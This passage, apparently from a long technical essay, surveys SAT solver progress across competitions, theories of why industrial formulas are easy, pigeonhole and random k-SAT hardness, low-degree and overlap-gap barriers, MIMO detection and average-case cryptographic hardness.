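| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer averaged 94 formulas, and old solvers on the new computer averaged 80. The two teams tie at 124 if a formula counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers finished it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware. The result favors software less strongly than the MILP result, where software clearly contributed more than hardware. But it still contradicts Yampolskiy's prediction that further gains would come from hardware, because the new solvers finished more than twice as many formulas as the old ones when both ran on the new computer.

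The gains from hardware and software also don't simply add up. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas. The new computer alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum. Because new solvers added 41 formulas on the old computer and 111 on the new one, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the progress came from software.

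Part of the speedup may come from programmers writing solvers to suit the computers of their time. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, but on the old computer it solved 29 fewer formulas than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, though they suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and tuning suited modern hardware.

The interaction could also come from counting solved formulas. Suppose better hardware and better software each make solving ten times faster, and most of the unsolved formulas need a speed-up of 10 to 100 times. Either improvement alone would solve few of these formulas, but both together would solve most, even though neither made the other more effective. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure how much faster each solver became.

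More seriously, nobody checked the answers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus". They found that zChaff had declared one formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second when every other solver except Grasp found it unsatisfiable. They counted at least nine such disagreements for the old solvers on the new computer. Correcting these errors would favour the new solvers, so the experiment probably understates the progress in software. Wrong answers may also have inflated Grasp's suspiciously high score on the old machine.

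### Thirty years of competition winners

Biere and colleagues collected the source code of past competition winners, or the runnable programs where the code was lost, and ran them on identical computers from 2016. The oldest was Boehm1, which won the first competition in 1992. The old programs needed nearly 10,000 lines of repairs. Some had silently cut off long clauses, and Boehm1 couldn't read a formula with more than 1,000 variables. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on any formula in the six competition sets.

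The table shows how many formulas some of these solvers finished, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The last column comes from the project's 2024 update and covers formulas from two decades of competitions.

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| SatELite, 2005 | 64 | 156 | 148 | 2,598 |
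| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 75 | 212 | 191 | 3,214 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 80 | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 80 | 245 | 284 | 3,953 |

Newer solvers do better on every set, including the 2002 and 2011 formulas, so their advantage isn't limited to recent competitions, which may choose formulas that suit them. Progress has been uneven. Biere and colleagues found that the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 formulas from the 2022 set, while the 2020 winner solved 276. They estimate that such a jump happens every three to five years. Preprocessing accounts for the mid-2000s jump, and they credit the later one to a combination of techniques, including more aggressive variable elimination and local search. Local search starts from a complete assignment and improves it by changing a few variables at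 a time.

Solvers have also recently improved much more at finding solutions than at proving that none exists. Between the 2014 and 2021 winners, the number of satisfiable formulas solved in the anniversary set rose by 26 per cent, from 1,538 to 1,932, while the number of unsatisfiable ones rose by 5 per cent, from 1,932 to 2,021. This helps a planner who needs a workable plan more than one who wants proof that no better plan exists.

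Progress levels off in the 2002 column. Three Kissat versions and the 2019 winner each solved only 80 of the 100 formulas, even though the formulas came from a competition held two decades earlier.

### Was there a breakthrough?

Biere and colleagues began the project partly to refute a claim that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for nearly two decades. The claim's best-known proponents are Marques-Silva and Sakallah, who introduced clause learning. Marques-Silva made the claim in a 2019 talk, and Sakallah in a 2023 seminar.

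The Museum's results show that solvers kept improving. The best solvers of 2002 and 2003 finished at most 77 of the formulas from 2022, and the best solver of 2021 finished 284. Biere and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the view that there was no major "progress", but that is a different claim. All the recent winners still rely on clause learning, which no later idea has replaced, so a researcher can reasonably believe both that solvers kept improving and that the last fundamental change came around 2001.

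Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that all of them have competed in or organised the SAT competitions. They point out that developers test new solvers on formulas from earlier competitions, so a solver should do better on formulas that were public during its development.

The choice of formulas can change which solver ranks higher. The winner of the 2023 competition, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas, while the 2022 winner solved 232. But on the 2022 formulas, the 2022 winner solved 281 and the 2023 winner 272. Even the 2019 version of CaDiCaL beat the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022 on the 2023 formulas. Teams submit formulas of their own to each competition, and Biere and colleagues suspect that in 2023 several teams submitted ones that suited their solvers' techniques.

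The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from incremental solving, in which a program calls a solver on many related problems instead of one big one. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva point out in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* that most applications use solvers this way. For example, a program looking for the cheapest schedule may check whether one exists for under $1,000, then for under $900, adding a few clauses each time. MaxSAT, the problem of finding the most valuable set of clauses that can all be true together, is usually solved this way.

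*The SAT Museum* reports that Kochemazov and colleagues compared competition winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat, whose best-known version dates from 2008. On MaxSAT problems, they found that the newer solvers did better in only two families of instances. If that result holds generally, people who use SAT solvers for optimisation gained little from a decade of advances in competition solvers.

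One plausible technical reason is that a solver that has eliminated a variable to simplify one question may need it again for the next, so heavy preprocessing is harder to use when the formula keeps changing. Kissat doesn't support incremental solving, according to *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025).

But the result doesn't hold for every incremental task. In later work on finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. In another comparison, on formulas from software and hardware verification, newer solvers also beat MiniSat, although the competition's runner-up came only seventh. Progress on competition formulas therefore carries over to other uses, but not reliably.

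### The competitions since 2024

Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track of the 2024 competition. University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* describes the runners-up as far behind, although they were built from earlier versions of Kissat. Kissat's developers entered essentially the same program in 2025, so that year's result roughly measures how much everyone else improved in a year.

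*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, a modified Kissat called AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas. The Kissat entry from the original developers came second with 321, and another modified Kissat came third with 317. Compared with the second-place entry, the winner solved more satisfiable formulas (173 to 163) but fewer unsatisfiable ones (154 to 158).

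A different combination, satsuma-iter+kissat, won in 2026. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that it solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. This total is not comparable with the previous year's 327, because the formulas change every year and the 2026 rules allowed between 300 and 600 of them. Satsuma is a preprocessor that looks for symmetries, which are ways to relabel the variables that leave the formula unchanged. A pairing of Satsuma and Kissat also entered in 2025 but did not reach the top three.

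The parallel tracks show that extra hardware adds little. The best solver finished 300 formulas on 32 cores, within 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores, within 200 seconds each. The 800-core runs had up to 32 times as much processor time per formula as the single-core runs. If all three tracks used the same formulas, the extra processor time yielded only 25 more solutions, though the solutions came much sooner. Koch and colleagues similarly found that old MILP solvers gained little from running for longer.

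Most of this progress depends on a small number of people. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the competition gave a special award to Armin Biere, who leads the group behind Kissat, because many winning solvers were built on his open-source programs. The slow gains of recent years may therefore partly reflect how few people work on new solvers, rather than how little is left to find. AI agents that write solvers could speed up progress.

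### Why industrial formulas yield

Clause learning lets a solver exploit regularities in a formula, but it doesn't explain why formulas from chip design or logistics have any. Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure to explain why these formulas are easy to solve. A good explanation would identify a structure that appears in real formulas, guarantees that they are easy and predicts how long a solver takes, but none of the proposed structures does all three.

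Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed **backdoors** in 2003. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given suitable values, leaves a formula simple enough for a fast method to finish. The researchers found very small backdoors in practical problems, including one of 12 variables in a logistics planning formula with 6,783. Someone who knew which 12 would need to try at most 4,096 settings.

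But there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so a small backdoor helps only if the solver has a way to find it. Solvers may do this by favouring variables involved in recent conflicts.

The backdoor found in the logistics formula works for one lucky setting of its variables. In 2005, Philip Kilby, John Slaney, Sylvie Thiébaux and Toby Walsh found that the size of the smallest such backdoor wasn't correlated with a backtracking solver's running time. The running time was correlated with the size of the smallest backdoor that works for every setting. Backdoors of that kind are often larger, and finding the smallest one can take longer than solving the formula.

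**Community structure** is easier to measure. Draw a point for each variable and a line between any two that share a clause. If the points fall into clusters with many lines inside them and few between them, the formula has strong community structure. The usual measure is modularity,

Q = (share of lines inside clusters) − (share expected if the same lines were placed at random).

The earlier 1,000-variable formula, with 100 separate groups of ten, would have a Q of about 0.99 if each group had the same number of lines. In 2012 Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy found that most industrial formulas have high modularity and that random ones don't. In 2014 Zack Newsham and colleagues reported that Q and the number of communities predicted running time better than the numbers of variables and clauses did.

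However, high modularity doesn't make a formula easy. If you add thousands of small, separate, trivial formulas to a very hard one, the combined formula has high modularity and is just as hard as before. In 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved more generally that SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to formulas with good community structure, and that some randomly generated formulas with high modularity are hard for clause-learning solvers. Real formulas that are easy to solve must have some further property that these lack.

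Low **treewidth** does guarantee that a formula can be solved quickly. If the variables form a line and each shares clauses only with its neighbours, a program can move along the line, storing only which values of the current variable are compatible with everything behind it. Treewidth is roughly the number of variables such a program has to keep track of at once. For a formula with n variables and treewidth k, the program needs about 2^k × n steps, so a million variables are manageable at a treewidth of 10 but infeasible at 100.

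In some families of formulas from planning and hardware checking, treewidth stays small however large the formulas get. But most real formulas have large treewidth, and solvers often finish them anyway. Low treewidth therefore explains why some formulas are easy, but not most of the solvers' success.

Edward Zulkoski and colleagues compared these measures in 2017 on nearly 7,000 industrial and hand-made formulas. Each measure alone was only weakly correlated with the time a clause-learning solver took. Combinations of measures predicted it much better, which suggests that several kinds of structure matter and that nobody has yet found a single property that explains them. So no one can confidently predict whether a solver will finish a new planning problem in a second or never.

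### Short proofs and hidden ones

Another approach is to study proofs instead of graphs. When a clause-learning solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, the clauses it learned form a proof by resolution. In the conference example, three resolution steps proved that the keynote was impossible. So if every resolution proof for some formula is enormous, clause learning alone can't refute it quickly, however cleverly the solver chooses its variables.

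Theorists showed around 2010 that a clause-learning solver that restarts often, and always makes the right choices, can find a resolution proof not much longer than the shortest one. But the right choices are hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a resolution proof that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest.

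Proof length therefore limits a solver's speed but is little use for predicting it, because in practice finding a short proof requires solving the formula. Competitions measure the proofs afterwards, since a solver gets credit for an unsatisfiable formula only if it supplies a checkable proof. Codel and colleagues report that checking a proof takes roughly as long as finding it.

This account at least explains why a formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. An industrial formula with a million variables may have a short proof that involves only a few thousand of them, while some very small formulas have no short resolution proof.

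### Pigeons that defeat clause learning

The best-known examples of small, hard formulas are about fitting pigeons into holes. One such task is to put 21 pigeons into 20 holes so that no two share a hole. A child can see why this is impossible. Written as a SAT formula, the task has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. It has 21 clauses that each require one pigeon to have a hole, and 4,200 that each forbid two particular pigeons from sharing a particular hole.

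Counting shows at once that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, but a clause-learning solver can't count. It can learn that a particular arrangement of some of the pigeons fails, but many other arrangements differ only in which pigeon is where. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof that the pigeons don't fit grows exponentially with the number of holes. Choosing variables better, improving the data structures or using a faster computer can't get round that theorem as long as the solver uses only resolution.

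A solver can change its rules of inference, however. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) adapts a technique from integer programming that exploits the fact that the holes are interchangeable. With five pigeons and four holes, swapping the occupants of holes 1 and 2 would turn any solution with pigeon 1 in hole 1 into another with pigeon 1 in hole 2. The solver can therefore forbid pigeon 1 from using hole 1 without making a solvable formula unsolvable.

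Resolution doesn't allow this step, because it can add only clauses that every solution satisfies. The stronger system also allows clauses that exclude some solutions, provided the solver can show how to turn each excluded solution into one that remains. The solver records that transformation, here the swap of two holes, in the proof so that another program can check it.

Repeating the argument lets the solver assume that pigeon 1 is in hole 4, that pigeon 2 is not in hole 1 or 2, and that pigeon 3 is not in hole 1. The swaps needed for pigeon 2 involve only holes that pigeon 1 isn't using, so they don't disturb what the solver has already fixed. The rest follows without any search:

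1. Pigeon 1 has hole 4, so no other pigeon can use it.
2. Pigeon 2 can't use holes 1, 2 or 4, so it goes in hole 3.
3. Pigeon 3 can't use holes 1, 3 or 4, so it goes in hole 2.
4. Pigeon 4 has only hole 1 left.
5. Pigeon 5 has nowhere to go.

The same procedure works for 21 pigeons and 20 holes. Once the solver has ruled out 190 placements, the remaining steps follow automatically, so the proof is short instead of exponentially long.

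Other methods have the same effect. A system called extended resolution lets the solver add new variables that stand for combinations of old ones, and Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that it has short proofs for the pigeonhole formulas. The winner of the 2023 competition used a limited form of extended resolution. In integer programming, the difficulty disappears if the model has one constraint per hole. The pigeon constraints add up to at least 21 placements and the hole constraints to at most 20, so the solver finds the contradiction before it branches.

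These formulas matter for planning because larger problems can hide similar counting problems. A factory that has to run 21 jobs on 20 identical machines in the same hour faces this problem, and a solver without the right form of reasoning could spend years on it. The difficulty depends on the method as well as the problem, so a planner that can't recognise the pattern is at a disadvantage that more hardware would not make up for.

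Anders and colleagues ran CaDiCaL with and without their technique for exploiting symmetry, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. On 137 artificial formulas chosen for their symmetry, the average time fell from 3,139 seconds to 1,250. On 5,344 formulas from past competitions, it fell only from 1,608 seconds to 1,505, or about 6 per cent. Some of these formulas gained far more, including 67 that took about a second with the technique and were still unsolved after 5,000 seconds without it, but those 67 are just over 1 per cent of the collection. Most of the formulas that remain difficult either have no symmetry of this kind or are hard for some other reason. Random formulas are the extreme case, because they have hardly any regularities to exploit.

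## Random instances that resist known algorithms

The difficulty of random formulas matters more to a planner if hard instances are common. If only a theorist would build them, a planner will rarely meet one. But if most instances of some natural kind are hard, the planner can't rely on getting an easy one and needs a method that nobody has found yet.

### What "easy on average" means

Average-case complexity measures how hard a problem is when its instances come from a stated distribution, such as randomly generated formulas. The obvious definition of "easy", that the average running time grows polynomially, gives odd results. Suppose a program takes n steps on nearly every instance of size n, and 2^n steps on one instance in 2^n. Its average is about n + 1 steps. If a slower machine squares every running time, the average rises to more than 2^n, even though the slow instances are just as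 rare.

Leonid Levin fixed this in the 1980s by averaging a small power of the running time. If T is the number of steps a program takes, the problem is easy on average when, for some constant ε greater than 0, the average of T^ε grows no faster than in proportion to n. That limits how many slow instances there can be:

share of instances that take more than t steps ≤ C × n / t^ε,

where C is a constant. With ε = 1/2, for example, if the limit allows 1 per cent of instances to be unfinished after an hour, it allows only 0.1 per cent after 100 hours.

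Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) interprets the definition as a contest. Someone trying to stump the program must draw, on average, at least t^ε / (C × n) random instances to find one that takes t steps. The poser therefore has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo imagines Professor Grouse, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can present afterwards. Nobody knows whether such problems exist, so Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, all consistent with present knowledge.

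"A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity" describes five possible worlds, two of which have one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from the product. The last world also has public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap.

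| World | What is true there | What it means for a clever solver |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equivalent in practice | Finding the best plan is about as easy as checking one |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard | Nearly every problem that turns up is solvable |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not along with their answers | Many typical problems stay out of reach, and so does secure cryptography |
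| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Grouse can set problems that he can answer and Gauss can't |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Grouse can even agree on an answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world. People who say worst cases don't matter in practice are in effect assuming we live in Heuristica, at least for the problems they care about.

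Even in Heuristica, long plans can be slow to work out, because the time to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to come up with it. Suppose the first problem takes a day to produce and two days to solve, and its answer leads to a second problem. The second has then taken three days to produce and may take six to solve, and the third has taken nine days to produce and may take 18 to solve. These times triple with each problem, so the tenth would not appear for about 54 years. In Algorithmica, the time to solve a problem would not depend on how long it took to produce.

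Impagliazzo's practical example is designing the smallest circuit that does a given job. A method that can check most circuits may still fail on the smallest ones, because these are not typical. A planner that keeps improving its own plans could similarly drift towards unusual instances on which its methods fail.

### How a little noise helps the simplex method

For linear programs, the bad cases do seem to be rare exceptions. The simplex method, in use since 1948, moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans until no neighbouring corner is better. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, write that the number of moves in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Yet for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, theorists have built linear programs that force the method to make exponentially many moves.

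Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, found a way to explain the difference. An opponent chooses a linear program with d variables and n constraints to make the algorithm run as slowly as possible, scaled so that the numbers in each constraint are not too large. A small random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then shifts each number in the constraints. The smoothed complexity is the average running time after these shifts, for the program that makes this average largest. It approaches the worst case as σ approaches 0, and an ordinary average case when σ is large enough for the errors to outweigh the opponent's choices.

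Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity, but their bound was enormous. Later papers lowered it, including *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2022), and Bach and Huiberts lowered it further.

| Result | Bound on the number of moves grows as | If the noise is ten times smaller, the bound rises |
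|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ^(−30) × d^55 × n^86 | 10^30 times |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^(−3/2) × d^(13/4) × (log n)^(7/4) | 32 times |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) | 3.2 times |

Bach and Huiberts also proved that some linear programs still require about σ^(−1/2) moves after the noise is added, whatever rule the simplex method uses, so the exponent −1/2 can't be improved.

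The geometry gives an idea of why noise helps. The version of the method in these proofs follows the outline of the region's shadow on a flat plane, and the number of moves is the number of corners on that outline. The turns at the corners add up to 360 degrees, so if there are a billion corners, the average turn is less than a millionth of a degree. Random errors much larger than that remove most of the corners, so a bad case stays bad only if its numbers are exact to many decimal places, which measured costs and travel times never are.

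Linear programming isn't NP-hard, however, so this success is little evidence about NP-hard planning. Researchers have applied smoothed analysis to some methods for harder problems, including the 2-opt rule for the travelling salesman problem, which improves a tour by swapping two of its links at a time. But such a rule can stop quickly at a tour that is longer than necessary. SAT formulas have no numbers to change slightly, so the nearest equivalent is to replace some of the clauses at random, and random clauses can themselves make a formula hard.

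### Random 3-SAT and the threshold near 4.27

To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program repeatedly picks three of the n variables, negates each with a probability of one half, and joins them into a clause. Almost every large formula has a solution when the density, or number of clauses per variable, is below a critical value, and almost none does when the density is above it.

A rough calculation shows why there must be a limit. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. This average falls below 1 when the density passes ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The real threshold is lower because a few exceptional formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull up the average. At a density of 4.5, formulas with 1,000 variables have on average about 10^40 solutions, but hardly any of them have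 even one.

Physicists predicted a threshold of about 4.267 for random 3-SAT with methods they could not fully justify. According to Gamarnik (2026, *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*), mathematicians had not proved that 3-SAT has a fixed threshold until 2026, when Carenini proved that one exists for every clause length. OpenAI's internal model found another proof soon afterwards, and the problem was one of several hundred open problems that it solved. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*) then proved that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.26678429403, which agrees with the physicists' figure to nine significant digits. The best-known lower bound is only 3.52. Panchenko (2026, *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*) gives an exact but complicated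 formula for the threshold and says it remains open whether the physicists' simpler prediction is always right.

The threshold matters for planners because problems are hardest there. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) describes experiments in which running times exploded near the threshold and fell on either side. At low densities a solver soon finds one of the many solutions, and at high densities each guess has so many consequences that contradictions appear early. Near the threshold, a solver can set a large share of the variables before a wrong early choice leads to a contradiction.

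The difficulty is easier to prove for formulas that have no solution. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that at a fixed density such as six clauses per variable, almost every random 3-SAT formula with n variables is unsatisfiable, but every resolution proof of this has at least (1 + ε)^n clauses, for some constant ε greater than 0. Clause-learning solvers therefore need exponentially long proofs for these formulas, as they do for the pigeonhole formulas. But random formulas lack the symmetry that a solver could exploit in the pigeonhole formulas, and the lower bound covers nearly all of them rather than one artificial family.

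The bound applies only to resolution. The algorithm AI models used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis solves these formulas in subexponential time, so it can't be implicitly producing resolution proofs. It offers no benefit at practical sizes.

Finding a solution just below the threshold may be much easier than proving that none exists just above it. Survey propagation, a method from physics, estimates how strongly the clauses force each variable, sets the most strongly forced variables, and repeats. Gamarnik wrote in a 2021 review that when clauses are short, the method is highly effective and may even succeed on satisfiable formulas in general.

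### Solutions that nobody knows how to find

With longer clauses, even satisfiable formulas seem to defeat every known method. In random k-SAT, each clause has k variables. Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, compare two densities for large k. Solutions exist up to about

2^k × ln 2,

but the best polynomial-time algorithm known, which Amin Coja-Oghlan published in 2010 under the name Fix, finds them only up to about

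2^k × (ln k) / k.

For k = 20, these expressions put the satisfiability threshold at about 727,000 clauses per variable and the highest density that known fast algorithms can handle at about 157,000. Between these densities, almost every formula has a solution, but nobody has a fast method that reliably finds one. The ratio of the two densities grows from 4.6 at k = 20 to 15 at k = 100. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (October 2026) still gives the density that the Fix algorithm reaches as the limit for efficient search, and notes that the new threshold proof doesn't supply a faster algorithm.

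Gamarnik's 2021 survey gives an even starker example, which he calls "embarrassing". Imagine a club in which any two members have a 50% chance of knowing each other. The task is to find a large group who all know one another. A simple method is to pick anyone, discard everyone that person doesn't know, and repeat. Each pick halves the remaining candidates, so a club of N members yields a group of about log₂ N, or about 20 people in a club of a million. The largest group is about twice as big when N is large. In 1976, Richard Karp posed the challenge of beating this method, and 45 years later nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm that did so by a fixed percentage.

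These gaps are the best evidence that hardness limits algorithms on more than a few artificial cases. Mixed-integer solvers have become vastly faster over the same decades, but on large random graphs no one has improved on a method simple enough to state in one sentence. NP-hardness can't explain this failure, because it concerns the worst case and these graphs are typical.

### The overlap gap

One explanation is that once the density of a random k-SAT formula rises past about 2^k × (ln k) / k, its solutions break up into an exponential number of separate clusters. In almost every solution, nearly every variable is then frozen, meaning that changing it requires changing a sizeable share of the others. A method that improves an assignment a few variables at a time has trouble moving between clusters.

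Clusters alone don't prove that the problem is hard, because clustering is a property of typical solutions and an algorithm may find an atypical one. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) calls the clusters only a hypothetical explanation and turns to a stricter condition, the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two sufficiently good solutions are either close together or far apart, with no pair at a medium distance.

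For certain algorithms, a gap in the possible distances between solutions leads to a proof of failure. Suppose that in formulas with 1,000 variables, any two solutions differ in fewer than 100 variables or in more than 300. Suppose also that an algorithm is stable, so that replacing one clause changes at most 50 values in its answer. We run it on one formula, then replace the clauses one by one, running it again each time, until the formula is completely new. The last answer is unrelated to the first, so the two differ in about 500 variables. The difference from the first answer started at 0 and grew by at most 50 at a time, so at some step it was between 100 and 300. If the gap also holds between solutions to different formulas along the way, two correct answers can't differ by that amount, so the algorithm must have failed at least once.

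For random k-SAT, this basic argument only works at densities far above those at which the Fix algorithm finds solutions. Bresler and Huang therefore looked for forbidden patterns among several solutions at once. They ruled out low-degree polynomials, a class of algorithms whose answers are sums of terms that each depend on only a few pieces of the input. The class includes Fix and survey propagation with a limited number of rounds.

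| Method | Fails, for large k, above a density of about |
|---|---|
| Backtracking search | a constant × 2^k / k |
| Survey propagation | 2^k × (ln k) / k |
| Walksat, a form of local search | a constant × 2^k × (ln k)^2 / k |
| Low-degree polynomials | 4.911 × 2^k × (ln k) / k |

The first row supports the case for better algorithms, because Fix succeeds in polynomial time at densities where backtracking takes exponential time. On these formulas, a better algorithm helps more than any affordable amount of hardware. The last row suggests that such gains may soon run out, since a family of methods can't succeed at densities more than about five times those Fix can handle.

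But the restriction to large k is serious. If one ignores the smaller terms, k must be at least 22 for the low-degree limit to fall below the density at which solutions disappear. The limit therefore gives no reason to think that satisfiable 3-SAT formulas are hard, and people rarely write clauses with 22 variables.

### Where these barriers give the wrong answer

The overlap gap property and low-degree bounds rule out particular classes of algorithms. Many researchers treat them as evidence about all fast algorithms, but that inference has been wrong several times.

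The oldest counterexample uses parity equations, each of which requires an odd or an even number of certain variables to be true. Suppose exactly one of Ann and Bo is coming to dinner, and exactly one of Bo and Cy is. Adding the two conditions cancels Bo and shows that Ann and Cy either both come or both stay away. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, repeats this step until every variable is settled, which takes about n^3 steps for n variables. Yet random parity equations have the overlap gap property, and low-degree polynomials also fail on them.

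However, elimination is sensitive to noise. If 1 per cent of the equations are wrong, the sum of 100 of them is right only about 57 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that theorists therefore made resistance to noise an essential part of the low-degree conjecture. The conjecture is that if low-degree polynomials can't detect a hidden pattern in random data, no polynomial-time method can, provided that the data contain some noise and the pattern treats all positions alike.

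The conjecture is also false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Kothari, 2025) disproved a version about slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the standard one. Mao constructed random-looking networks in which any small set of links behaves exactly like a series of coin tosses. Low-degree polynomials use only small sets of links, so they can't distinguish these networks from random ones. But multiplying entries of a table of links in the right way produces a larger table whose columns depend on one another, which Gaussian elimination can detect. The test takes time proportional to the size of the network and still works when a small fixed share of the links is randomised.

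*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) gives another example, this one with no hidden algebra. It proves that finding the shortest path through a random network has the property, although navigation apps solve this problem almost instantly.

Kothari still regards low-degree bounds as evidence of hardness, if used with care. That seems right for random k-SAT, where nobody has found hidden algebraic structure despite decades of trying. But a superintelligence would look for the kind of method these bounds don't cover, and Mao's result shows that such methods can exist even when all the standard evidence suggests a problem is hard.

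### A gap that closed in 2026

Multiple-input, multiple-output (MIMO) detection, a problem from wireless communication, is a small test of whether such gaps are permanent. N antennas each send +1 or −1 at the same moment, and N receivers each pick up a different mixture of all the signals, plus noise. A computer that knows how the signals mix must recover every sign. This is NP-hard for arbitrary mixtures. Papailiopoulos (2026) studies random mixtures in *Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold*.

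An exhaustive search would try all 2^N combinations of signs and choose the one that best fits the received signals. It succeeds if the signal-to-noise ratio, ρ, is high enough. N wrong answers differ from the correct one in a single sign, and noise makes each of them fit better than the correct one with a probability of roughly e^(−ρ/2). The expected number that fit better is therefore about N × e^(−ρ/2), which falls below 1 when ρ exceeds 2 ln N, or about 13.8 for 1,000 antennas. The best previous guarantee for a polynomial-time method required 4 ln N, or twice the signal power.

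Papailiopoulos's paper closes this gap with a method that first makes a rough estimate of each signal with ordinary linear algebra and rounds it to +1 or −1. The method then keeps flipping whichever sign improves the fit most, until no flip helps. For any ρ of at least 2 ln N, the probability of even one wrong sign tends to zero as N grows, and the method takes about N^3 steps. The paper also proves that even exhaustive search fails slightly below 2 ln N, so a cleverer method could improve on this threshold only in lower-order terms.

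GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 proved these results after Papailiopoulos posed the problem. The algorithm is old. Engineers had studied close relatives of it since the 1990s, and calculations from physics had already suggested 2 ln N. The gap existed because people could prove too little about existing methods, and nobody had shown an overlap gap or a similar barrier between the two thresholds. The results show that a gap between theory and known guarantees doesn't always reflect real hardness, but they don't suggest that the gap in random k-SAT will close too.

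In MIMO detection, too, exponential growth can matter little at ordinary sizes. The sphere decoder, an exact search method, seemed to run in polynomial time in practice, but in 2005 Joakim Jaldén and Björn Ottersten proved that its average number of steps grows exponentially at any fixed ρ. When ρ is 2 ln N, their lower bound on that number is 2^(N / (4ρ + 2)) − 1, which is between two and three steps for 64 antennas, about 180,000 for 1,000 antennas and 6 × 10^39 for 10,000.

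### Hardness on purpose

Ciphers depend on average-case hardness, since almost every key has to be hard to break. The person who generates an instance must also know its solution, because the solution is the key. In the hypothetical world called Pessiland, hard instances are plentiful, but people can't use them to keep secrets because no one can generate a hard instance together with its solution.

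People trust most ciphers because attempts to break them have failed. When Impagliazzo wrote, every known public-key system that was still secure depended on factoring large numbers or on closely related problems. He saw no theoretical reason why these problems should be hard. Twenty years of research had greatly improved the slow methods for solving them but had not produced a fast one. He called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

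Some newer cryptographic systems are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker typically has to find an unusually short step from one grid point to another. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve random instances of a certain lattice problem could also solve the worst instances of a related one. Gamarnik's 2021 survey mentions this theorem, which is of a rare kind. It implies that if the related problem has any hard instances, typical instances of the first problem are hard too. Nobody has proved anything like this for random 3-SAT or for finding groups of acquaintances.

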